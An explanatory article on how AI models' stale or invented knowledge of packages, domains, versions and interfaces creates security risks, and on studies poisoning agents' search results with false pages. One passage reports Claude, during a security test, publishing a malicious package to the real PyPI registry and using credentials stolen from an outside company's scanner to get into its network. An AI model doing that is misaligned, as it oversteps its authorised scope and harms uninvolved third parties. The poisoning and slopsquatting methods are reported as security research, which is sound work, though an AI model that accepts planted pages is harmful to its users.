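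The figure of one half is probably too high. Of those 90 alarms, 54 concern names such as "pil", "faiss" and "skimage", which are the correct names for importing well-known packages. The software collected names from import lines, so the model's programs may have been correct, as in the "cv2" case. These names are still risky for an agent. If it reads "import skimage" in a program and then tries to install "skimage", it gets whatever someone has published under that name instead of the real package, "scikit-image".

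The second program relied mostly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page, both of which an attacker can fake. A legitimate package released last week may also have one maintainer and no history, so this evidence is weakest for software missing from a model's training data.

### Login pages that the brand doesn't own

Models also invent web addresses. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers at the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 well-known brands. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) reports that the prompts were ordinary requests for help finding a brand's login page, and SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* identifies the model as GPT-4.1.

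The model gave 131 website names, and the brands didn't control 34% of them. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked (owned but without a real site) or inactive, and 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. If each name was counted only once, these figures don't support Netcraft's warning that more than one in three users could end up at the wrong site, because the model may have given the right answer far more often than each wrong one. The brands were also famous, with years of web pages about them, so the cutoff explains few of the invented names. Some of the inactive names could be addresses that a brand once used and gave up, but the published breakdown doesn't separate those from inventions.

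In June 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger test in *Phantom Squatting*. The researchers sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models and received 2.1 million web addresses. About 250,000 of the invented domains (the part of a web address that people register) were still available, roughly 270 per brand.

Because no attacker would register 270 domains to imitate one company, the researchers looked for the domains that a model gives even with its randomness set low, and those that both models give. They designed the prompts to bring out errors, for instance by getting a model to accept a false premise, so the total doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive a bad address.

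Unit 42 then watched the most promising domains and saw attackers register some of them 18 to 51 days after the models produced them. One became a phishing site that used a kit called Montana Empire, which the kit's author had built with an AI coding assistant. Both models came out before the attackers registered these domains, so the models can't have learned them from the attacks.

It is hard to show that phishers get their domain names from language models. An attacker imitating a bank can think of adding "login" or "portal" to the bank's name without help, and a list of a quarter of a million plausible domains is bound to include some that phishers choose on their own. A bank could still use such a list to buy the most likely domains first.

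### Instructions that outlive their targets

An invented package name can last longer once somebody writes it down. *Agent Skills Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, from the security company Aikido, describes a nonexistent npm package whose name had spread to more than 200 code repositories as people copied agent instruction files without checking them. An Aikido researcher registered the name with a harmless placeholder and saw a few installations a day. Future models may train on those repositories, in which case newer training text would reinforce the mistake.

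Companies also publish outdated instructions for agents. Many websites now have an llms.txt file, a short guide that tells agents what the site offers and where to find it. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. A plugin had generated two thirds of them, so many site owners may never have read their own.

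Researchers from Pandex checked more than 8,000 such files for references that an outsider could claim. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they found some on 120 of 6,214 domains, about 2%. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* counts 237 faulty references. Some named packages that had disappeared, moved or never been published, and others contained typos. The researchers also found expired domains and abandoned addresses on hosting services, all free for anyone to claim.

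The researchers registered some of the invented package names themselves and added code that reported back when it ran. The first report arrived after four minutes, and the code eventually ran on agents at Fortune 500 companies. They also found one case where someone else had already used the trick with real malware.

The speed of that first report is weak evidence on its own, because security companies automatically install new packages to inspect them. Sophos' *When AI Doesn't Know the Target Is Real* describes such a case. During a security test, Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Claude created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real registry, where 15 systems outside the test downloaded it in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner. Claude's code stole credentials from it and used them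 to get further into the company's network.

Checking a name against the maker's official site doesn't help against these references, because the outdated name is on that site. Retraining the model wouldn't help either. Common Crawl cites studies showing that AI services make little use of llms.txt files, which limits the danger from those files, but ordinary installation pages go out of date in the same way.

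Expired domains are probably the clearest case of attackers being able to exploit a model's outdated knowledge, because anyone can buy them, but nobody knows how many of them models still recommend. The Pandex search covered website files, and the Netcraft and Unit 42 tests mixed abandoned addresses with invented ones. A useful study would take domains that changed hands after a model's cutoff, ask the model for the former owners' addresses, and count how often it gives the old domain. A company that moves to a new domain can protect agents with outdated knowledge by continuing to pay for the old one.

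## Outdated software versions with known flaws

An agent can get a package's name right and still install a version with known flaws, because registries keep old versions available. Version 41.0.3 of "cryptography", a Python package for encryption, has seven entries in the CVE catalogue but installs without a warning. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of a version that language models recommend.

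### Most choices date from years before the cutoff

Wang and colleagues built a test set called PinTrace from 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow since 2020. They gave each question to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using two different prompts. In one, they asked for a version number in a comment beside every imported package. In the other, they asked for a requirements file, which lists the packages Python's installer should fetch for a project.

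The models' behavior depended heavily on the format. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of packages in comments but for only 6% in requirements files. When a file names no version, the installer normally picks the newest compatible version, so the model's memory matters much less. The results below come from the comment prompt unless stated otherwise.

For each model, the researchers took the release dates of all the versions it chose and found the median. It lay between 9 and 31 months before the model's own cutoff, and about 16 months before it for GPT-5.4. The longest lag belonged to the model with the latest cutoff:

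| Model | Cutoff, as the model stated it | Median release date of chosen versions | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024 | July 2023 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | May 2023 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | March 2023 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | June 2023 | 31 |

Both ends of the range are uncertain. The developers of these four models don't publish cutoffs, so the researchers asked the models, which tend to give dates that are too early. Pęzik and colleagues found that Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2.5, had knowledge of the news up to about January 2025. If the newer model's knowledge reaches at least as far, its lag is 18 months or more. But Qwen3.5 came out only a month after its supposed cutoff, which would be unusually fast, so its lag may be shorter than 31 months.

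The release dates in the third column don't depend on any model's cutoff, and they all fall between March and July 2023. Comparing the three Qwen models also approximates the retraining test. If their stated cutoffs are roughly right, Qwen3.5's training text ran 13 months later than its predecessors', but its typical software version was only one to three months newer.

The age of the questions may explain some of the lag. Three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, and a model might choose an old version to suit an old question. But the questions' age can't explain all of the lag, since the typical version came out after most of them were asked.

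### How many of these versions had known flaws

Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers contained at least one software version with a known CVE. Around two thirds of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical.

Two choices in the study's design push these figures up. Wang and colleagues used only questions about packages with at least one CVE in their history. And when a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted the answer as vulnerable if that release had a known flaw. GPT-5.4 left out so few versions that this step can't have added much to its 46.2% result.

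GPT-5.4's requirements files are a useful comparison because the researchers filled in nearly all of the versions. Of those answers, 28.1% still included a known flaw, so even the newest releases were often vulnerable. The model's preference for old versions raised the share of flawed answers by roughly another 18 percentage points.

Many of the old versions also failed to install. The researchers ran the code on Python 3.12, which came out in October 2023 and dropped a component that many older packages need. A flawed version that works is more dangerous than one that fails to install, because a programmer can see the failure. Depending on the model, between 7.6% and 26.3% of answers used a version with a known flaw and still passed an automatic check that the packages installed and matched the code. GPT-5.4 had the highest share because its versions were the most likely to install.

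In about one case in ten, the version number had never existed. For example, models often specified version 4.8.0 of "opencv-python", whose real version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74. An invented version number is much safer than an invented package name, because only the package's owner can publish new versions.

### Most of the flaws were public before the cutoff

The cutoff is not the main cause. Wang and colleagues found that, for each model, between 72% and 91% of the CVEs in its chosen versions were public before its cutoff. The cutoff can directly account for only the remaining 9% to 28%, which the model could not have read about.

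A more likely cause, as with renamed installation commands, is the amount of old text in the training data. Tutorials, forum answers and requirements files may all list a 2023 version, while the warning about it may appear only in a vulnerability database and the release notes of the version that fixed it.

### Telling a model to be careful, and telling it which version to use

The researchers then tried three changes to the comment prompt. They told the model to avoid versions with known CVEs, or gave it a list of safe versions, or gave it the list along with descriptions of the packages' functions. The table shows the share of answers that still contained a known flaw, for five of the ten models:

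| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid flaws | Given safe versions | Given safe versions and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The instruction lowered the figure by at most 2.2 points for any model, and the figure rose by 4.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To follow the instruction, a model would have to recall which versions each CVE affects, and apparently it can't do this reliably even for flaws that its training text covered.

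With the list, the figure fell to between 10.9% and 27.6% across all ten models. It didn't reach zero, partly because every version of about 9% of the packages had a known flaw. The models also added packages that weren't on the list and chose their versions from memory.

On a separate set of programming tasks with tests, the list also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate from 7.3% to 45.9%, mostly because the packages now installed. GPT-5.4's package versions had mostly installed without the list, and its pass rate fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.7%.

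### Agents that can ask the registry

PinTrace tested models without tools. An agent can run a command such as "npm install", which looks up the newest version, so it may never use the version numbers it remembers.

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each. Among runs that used the expected package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an outdated version in 29%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Neither agent wrote an outdated version for packages from PyPI or npm, where installation commands chose the version, although few of the npm runs used the expected package.

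Both agents did it every time with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. No command looks up the version of a job's reusable steps, so the agents typed it from memory. For example, they wrote "v4" for a step whose newest release was 7.0.1. Without these runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

"Outdated" here means only that a newer version existed. Sharma and colleagues didn't count how many of the outdated versions had known flaws. Some may still include recent security fixes, because a label like "v4" points to the newest release in the 4 series.

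Most of the remaining difference between the agents came from Java packages. In 24 of 30 runs, Opus checked the Java registry before writing the version, while DeepSeek did so in 14. Checking didn't always help. DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated search index, and once kept an older version of a database connector "for predictability" after seeing the newest one.

The researchers also built YUL, a tool that blocks an outdated version before the agent can save it and replies with the newest one. Among runs in which the agent tried to write an outdated version, 93% with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek ended with the newest. Like the list in PinTrace, YUL supplies the correct version from outside the model, but the agent can't simply ignore YUL.

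Data from real projects suggests a smaller problem than PinTrace does. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined about 40,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), most of them written by agents. When agents added or updated a package, 2.46% of the versions they chose had a flaw that was already public, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available in 87% of the cases where agents chose a flawed one.

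The 2.46% figure covers all packages, including the many that have never had a CVE, and includes only flaws that were public at the time. PinTrace counted every flaw known by February 2026 in packages selected for their history of flaws. The comparison with people is also rough, since agents and people may have worked on different tasks.

But the agents' choices were harder to repair. The fix was in a new major version, which can break existing code, for 37% of the agents' choices and 13% of people's. Wang and colleagues report 95%, but they looked for a version with no known flaws at all, while Singla and colleagues looked for the first one that fixed the flaw in question.

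People also often use vulnerable versions. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) found that 75.8% of the open-source language model projects that listed their packages in a file included at least one vulnerable version. Those files list about 12 packages on average, and some of the versions may have had no known flaws when developers listed them.

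### What an attacker gains when everyone gets the same version

The models in PinTrace often chose the same old version of a package. When they gave a version for "requests", a package for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although the package has more than 50 releases. Version 3.14.0 made up 73% of the choices for "djangorestframework", and 1.24.3 made up 43% for "numpy".

Suppose agents and chatbots set up 10,000 new projects with the same package, and 75% get the same version. An attacker who writes an exploit for that version can try it on 7,500 projects. If the choices were spread evenly over 50 versions, an exploit that worked on only one of them would reach 200 projects. The real difference is smaller, because a flaw usually affects several consecutive versions.

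When models recommend the same old versions, attackers can also predict which versions new projects will use. They can ask the popular models what they recommend and prepare attacks on those versions, just as slopsquatters collect the package names that models invent. A new project normally starts with recent packages and becomes vulnerable as its owners neglect updates. A project that starts with a three-year-old version is vulnerable on its first day, to flaws for which working exploits may have been public for years.

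An attacker still has to find a project that uses the flawed version and get it to run the vulnerable code. A flaw in how a package reads images, for example, is harmless in a program that never opens an image from a stranger. PinTrace didn't test whether anyone could exploit the vulnerable code, and none of these studies documents an attack that relied on a model's choice of version.

Automatic update services such as GitHub's Dependabot catch many outdated packages, but Sharma and colleagues point out that these services only check a project after somebody uploads it. By then, the agent may already have installed the old version and run code with it on a machine that holds the programmer's passwords.

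### Packages compromised after the cutoff

Sometimes the newest version of a package is the dangerous one. On 8 September 2025, an attacker used an email faked to look like it came from npm to take over the account of a programmer who maintained some of the most popular JavaScript packages. The attacker published malicious versions of 18 of them, including "chalk" and "debug", with code that redirected cryptocurrency payments in the user's browser. The malicious versions stayed available for a few hours.

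No model in use that day could have learned about the attack in training. The models' training text would have described both packages as reliable, which they had been for years. Retraining would help only with later questions about the incident, since the next attack will also be newer than any training text.

An agent with outdated knowledge might have been safer that afternoon. If it had typed a version number from memory, it would have installed an older, clean release. An agent that ran an install command without a version number could have received the malicious release, and a tool like YUL, which rejects everything except the newest release, would have led it to install that one. Always installing the newest release protects against old flaws but increases exposure to new malware, so some projects wait a few days before they accept a new release.

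The agent's ignorance of the attack can matter more after the attack is over. npm no longer offers the malicious versions, but a company that keeps its own copies of packages may still have one. An agent that finds "debug" version 4.4.2 in an old project won't know from its training that the version is malicious. It would have to check a live vulnerability database, as it would for any ordinary flaw that became public after the cutoff.

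### Interfaces that no longer exist

A program uses a package or online service through its interface, meaning the names of its functions and the parameters they accept. When the owner removes part of an interface, code that relies on that part stops working. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots with tools, on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice.

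Because of that notice, the training data of a model with an April 2026 cutoff may mention the shutdown. But the data will also include years of code that uses the interface, and if the model assumes the date is still April, it will conclude the service is running.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models know changing interfaces, using 29 versions of three Python packages. It compared stable functions with functions that were added, removed or altered. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 on the stable functions and 86.4 on the changing ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4.

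Both models have cutoffs later than every version in the test, so the cutoff can't explain their lower scores on the changing functions. The gap also grew for newer versions. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code used each version by the time the models were trained, an explanation that also fits PinTrace.

Some older models had a cutoff in the middle of the tested period, so we can compare the effect of the cutoff with the effect of old text. Their scores on changing functions fell by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. For interfaces, then, the cutoff adds errors beyond those caused by old text.

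Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a web search tool for 16,444 of the questions but never used it. The instruction to output only the missing code may have discouraged searching, but coding agents often write code in much the same way.

Like a retired model, a removed interface is usually of little use to an attacker, because the program fails with an error. The danger comes from how the agent fixes the error. It can rewrite the code for the new interface, or it can install an older version of the package that still has the old one, along with any flaws that later versions fixed. Both agents in the YUL study sometimes deliberately chose an older release for compatibility.

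Models can struggle to rewrite code even when they have the right information. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 11 models about 270 interface changes made after their cutoffs. Given a short description of the change, the models tried to use the new interface in 75% of their programs, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share that ran by another 11 percentage points. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

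Some interface changes cause no error. Between Python 3.9 and 3.12, for example, the function that adds up a list of numbers became more accurate, so its results may no longer match totals that a company stored earlier. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python and two other widely used programs, many of which cause no error. They listed possible repairs for each task and tested every one.

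A check with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%. The 41% includes wrong repairs that a model might never choose, so it measures how weak the check is, not how often agents make the mistake. But an agent that relies on its memory of the old behavior has no reason to try the unusual input, so its tests will pass despite the wrong repair.

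## Search results about new things, as a repair and as a way in

An agent can fetch a newer page when its knowledge of a package, product or company is missing or out of date. This usually fixes the error, but it also makes the agent's next action depend on whoever wrote the page. If the subject appeared last week, there may be only one page to find.

### From query to answer

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to install Varnholt, the fictional database tool, and the agent decides to search with a query such as "install Varnholt database". A search engine compares the query with the pages in its index by counting shared words, comparing meanings, or both. To compare meanings, it converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It returns the best matches in order, often ten, each with a title, an address and a snippet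 of a sentence or two.

The agent can answer from the snippets or open some of the pages. The text it reads joins the programmer's request in its input. Both this text and the model's weights then influence every word of the answer, and normally no separate program compares the two. If a page gives the package name as "varnholt-db" but the weights favour "varnholt", the answer depends on which influence is stronger.

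Each step of a search can go wrong. A query that contains an outdated name tends to bring up outdated pages. Ranking mostly measures how well a page fits the query, and a false page can fit as well as a true one. Search engines also consider reputation, such as how many other sites link to a page, but even accurate pages about a week-old product have few such links.

### What search repairs

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, an early test of this repair. Its 600 questions either rest on a false premise or have answers that never change, change slowly or change within a year. In April 2023, models without search answered between 0.8% and 46.4% of the test questions correctly. GPT-4 never scored above 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent facts. Adding Google results, sorted by date, to GPT-4's prompt raised its overall accuracy by 32.6 percentage points,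 or by 49 points under a stricter standard that failed an answer for any false or outdated detail.

FreshQA is no longer a good test of search, because its questions stay the same and many of their answers change slowly. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 74.3% of FreshQA's questions without internet access. They built a replacement with new questions from recent news. Their main results come from 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

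| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

Some low scores have little to do with reading. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, formatted its search commands incorrectly in 44% of cases. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.2 reached 90% with OpenAI's own search service, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's, and Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about why.

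These questions are also a favourable case, because they concern major news events with fixed answers, and GPT-5.1 wrote them from articles that came from about 100 reputable outlets or that Wikipedia cited. An agent that needs the package name of a tool launched last week has far less information to draw on.

### Turning back the search engine's clock

A search can also return only old pages, for instance when a company gives its agent a saved copy of the web. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, tested the effect with Google searches that excluded everything after a chosen date. They took the abstracts of papers on scientific breakthroughs, hid half or three quarters of the words, and asked an agent to fill the gaps using search. The search's date limit was three years before the paper's publication, at publication,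 or three years after. They scored each result by its similarity to the original abstract, where 1 means that the agent fully restored the meaning.

The date limit made a large difference to the weakest model. Xian and colleagues report that, with half the words hidden in papers from 2015, an agent using GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 when its search ran up to publication. It scored 0.66, no better than leaving the gaps empty, when the search stopped three years before publication. GPT-4o scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the same papers with all three limits. For papers from 2003, though, GPT-3.5 did best with the earliest limit. Each year contributed at most about 20 papers, so some of these differences may be chance.

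The agents could also use stored knowledge in place of the missing pages. In one example, the paper was about the Denisovans, an extinct human group that scientists identified around 2008, and the search covered only earlier years. The agent found nothing useful, reasoned that the work was not yet known at the search's date limit, and filled the gaps from what it already knew. It could do this because the discovery was much older than the model.

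There is no such fallback for anything newer than the model. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a test of a Claude Sonnet model with a January 2025 cutoff. The model scored 72% without search on multiple-choice questions about papers published after that date, 81% with search, and 70% when the search had a date limit. On older papers, the limit made almost no difference (82% without it and 81% with it). The gain on new subjects seems to come almost entirely from new pages, so it depends on those pages existing and being right.

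### Weighing a page against what the model knows

Bayes' rule describes how much a page should change an agent's mind:

odds after reading = odds before reading × L

Here L is how many times more likely the page would be to exist if its claim were true than if it were false. Suppose L is 9, and the page makes a false claim about a famous program. If the agent gives the claim a 1% chance based on its stored knowledge, the page moves the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or about 8%, and the agent should still reject the claim. If the program is new and the agent has no idea whether the claim is true, the claim starts at 50%, and the same page raises it to 90%.

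A second, equally reliable page that contradicts the first would divide the odds by 9 and return the agent to 50%. For a post-cutoff entity, there may be no second page. An attacker who knows this can make L almost worthless as evidence, because the attacker will publish the claim whether or not it is true. The agent can't easily tell such a page from one published in good faith, and it has no memory of the subject to make it suspicious.

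### False claims about old and new vulnerabilities

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested this difference on security agents, which examine software for flaws and work out whether an attacker could exploit them. Such agents often consult public write-ups of earlier cases. The researchers built a library of 8,651 write-ups and wrote false ones in the same style, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Each false write-up contained a wrong claim, often about a safeguard that supposedly blocked an attack. None gave the agent instructions, so they were not prompt injections.

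The agents worked on 11 practice puzzles and 11 real flaws from the CVE catalogue. The puzzles came from the training site Dreamhack and are discussed mostly in Korean, so few English pages could contradict a false write-up. In some runs, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up along with the task files. In others, the agent had to find it in the library, and the researchers removed the genuine write-ups from the library where necessary. They counted a claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on it.

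For the real flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 gave these results:

| Type of flaw | Flaws tested | False claims adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented (Jenkins, Log4Shell, Spring4Shell) | 3 | 0 |
| Published after the cutoff, including flaws in SharePoint, OpenSSL and n8n | 7 | 7 |
| Published after the cutoff, in the database Redis | 1 | 0 |

An earlier Claude model had adopted the false claim about Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing details of how Redis isolates the scripts that users run. Although the flaw was new, Redis is an old program, and the model knew enough about it to judge the claim. That didn't happen with SharePoint or OpenSSL, which are also old and well known. When the program itself is new, a model has no such background knowledge to use.

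Results on the puzzles were similar for other companies' models. When there was no honest write-up alongside the false one, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false claim in all nine puzzles tested, and Claude did so in all five. Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had adopted, but both models adopted others.

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent can use to refute a claim, and call this the Verification Boundary. If the files available to the agent contradict the claim, the agent rejects it. If only background knowledge could refute the claim, the outcome depends on the model. If neither could refute it, for example because it concerns how software behaves while running, the agent adopts it. None of the agents checked the exact version or ran a test to find out.

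This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. For the real flaws, the researchers assigned each claim's level partly by whether the agents had adopted it. For the seven new flaws, they chose false claims that the agent couldn't check against the flaw's description. The seven-out-of-seven result therefore shows what can happen under conditions that suit the attacker, but it is little evidence of how often security agents are misled in practice.

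The puzzles also show that the cutoff is only one cause of the weakness. Few pages described any of the puzzles, old or new. Newer training text would help with a flaw that many people have since written about, but a program that few people discuss could stay easy to lie about for years.

An agent that adopts a false claim may dismiss a real flaw, look for one that doesn't exist, or use a method that fails. Dismissing a real flaw is probably the most dangerous of these for a company that uses the agent for defence, because the agent reports that a server is safe and nobody repairs it.

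Two countermeasures helped. When the researchers told the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it couldn't, adoption fell from 100% to roughly zero on five puzzles where the agent had source code to fall back on. Comparing several write-ups also reduced adoption when the library contained honest ones. Neither method can make up for missing evidence, and evidence is often missing in the first days after somebody announces a flaw.

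### One false page among thousands of honest ones

An attacker may succeed even when honest pages are plentiful. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four miniature webs with 15,476 articles about invented organisations, products and events. No model could have stored knowledge of these, and they also removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. They then ran 587 questions with and without one false article at the top of the first search results.

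| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits, and several accurate articles contradicted the false one. But GPT-5 used its tools 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it, so the conflict led to almost no extra checking. The models also stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it as the top result, though the group was small.

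The false article may have had an advantage besides its position. An agent had to combine several honest articles to get a complete answer, while the false one could offer an answer that looked complete on its own. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check more.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes a similar experiment with difficult questions about real things. The researchers took 641 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires many searches, and for each generated a false document supporting a wrong answer. When they placed the document directly in the search results of agents based on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, about 80% of the agents' answers matched the wrong one. It made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth.

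They then mixed the 641 false documents into a collection of more than 100,000 ordinary ones and left the agent to find them. The larger model gave the false answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. That drop is only about 13 points, so many of the false answers probably replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. The researchers had written each document to match every detail of one question, which few attackers could do. But with more general false documents, each supporting one fact, the model still gave the false answer to 18.5% of the questions.

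After the agents saw a false document, they searched less and reported higher confidence. Salesforce describes the agents as switching from looking for an answer to trying to confirm the one they had found. They often found no support for the false answer but gave it anyway.

These results complicate the finding that honest write-ups protect an agent. Poisoned Playbooks had the agent compare several sources. In the other two experiments, honest documents were available, but the agents mostly didn't use them to overrule the false one. For a new product, there are few honest pages, and the agent may also stop at the first page it reads.

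### Invented facts that chatbots repeated

A BBC reporter, Thomas Germain, tried this on the real web with a single page. On his own little-visited website, he published an article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

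A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself on top, but it failed. Germain thinks it failed mainly because his version had more support by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC article, even though that article explained that the claim was false. His original page, about an invented subject, had no competition. According to Gizmodo, Google and ChatGPT stopped repeating his claim only after the story had become widely known.

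A made-up disease spread in much the same way. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they described it in two blog posts and two research papers in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting it as real, even though at least one of the papers stated outright that everything in it was made up. The chatbots probably found the texts by searching rather than through training, because so little time had passed.

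Both cases are anecdotes, and false pages that chatbots ignore go unreported. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a field experiment that gives some idea of these failures. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect, as one would expect if existing pages protect a subject.

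Other evidence on chatbots and false news supports this. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that chatbots sometimes cite Russian propaganda sites because of a "data void", a subject on which credible sources have published little. It found little evidence that such sites had manipulated the models. Chatbots can do well on falsehoods that journalists have already examined. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

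An accurate page doesn't always correct a model's answer, however. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections.

Small companies may be affected in a similar way. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky shop in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of these sites imitated real retailers, and others posed as shops that had closed. Smaller brands seemed to fare worst. More than half of the answers that included a risky site recommended it, which matters more if the user has asked an agent to place the order.

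### Keeping an old belief despite correct new text

Agents also make the opposite mistake, finding a correct page but still giving the outdated answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff among the models they tested. The facts included football transfers, company finances and the official labels of medicines.

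In one case from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, limited to PayPal's website and with Chriss's name in the query. It received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Chriss was in charge, citing an old article on the company's site. It made this mistake even though the prompt stated the date and the source was official.

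Search helped overall. With identical search results, Luna and six versions of openly available models were 27 to 42 percentage points more accurate at judging claims than without search. On open questions with search, they answered 85.8% to 95.4% correctly, excluding questions they declined to answer.

The remaining errors were much more common when the models read less. When they answered from snippets alone, 6.4% of answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. On sports questions, the openly available models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time from snippets and 2.1% of the time with an opened and cited page. In 27 of the 33 cases where a model gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer, so a user who clicked on the link would have found the correct fact.

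Models might skip reading the correct page on questions that are harder for other reasons, so the researchers also put that page in the prompt. Of 50 outdated claims about sports, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 when it had to find the page in the search results and none when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16, so for some models, providing the right text isn't enough.

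Walters and colleagues examined what happens inside the model in such cases by asking about footballers who had changed clubs. The prompt contained a list that named the old club and a current page that named the new one. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated after each layer how strongly the model favoured each club. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, the new club was often ahead in the upper layers, and the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had raised the new club's score but hadn't lowered the old one's enough. Because the prompt also named the old club, the test doesn't isolate the effect of stored knowledge.

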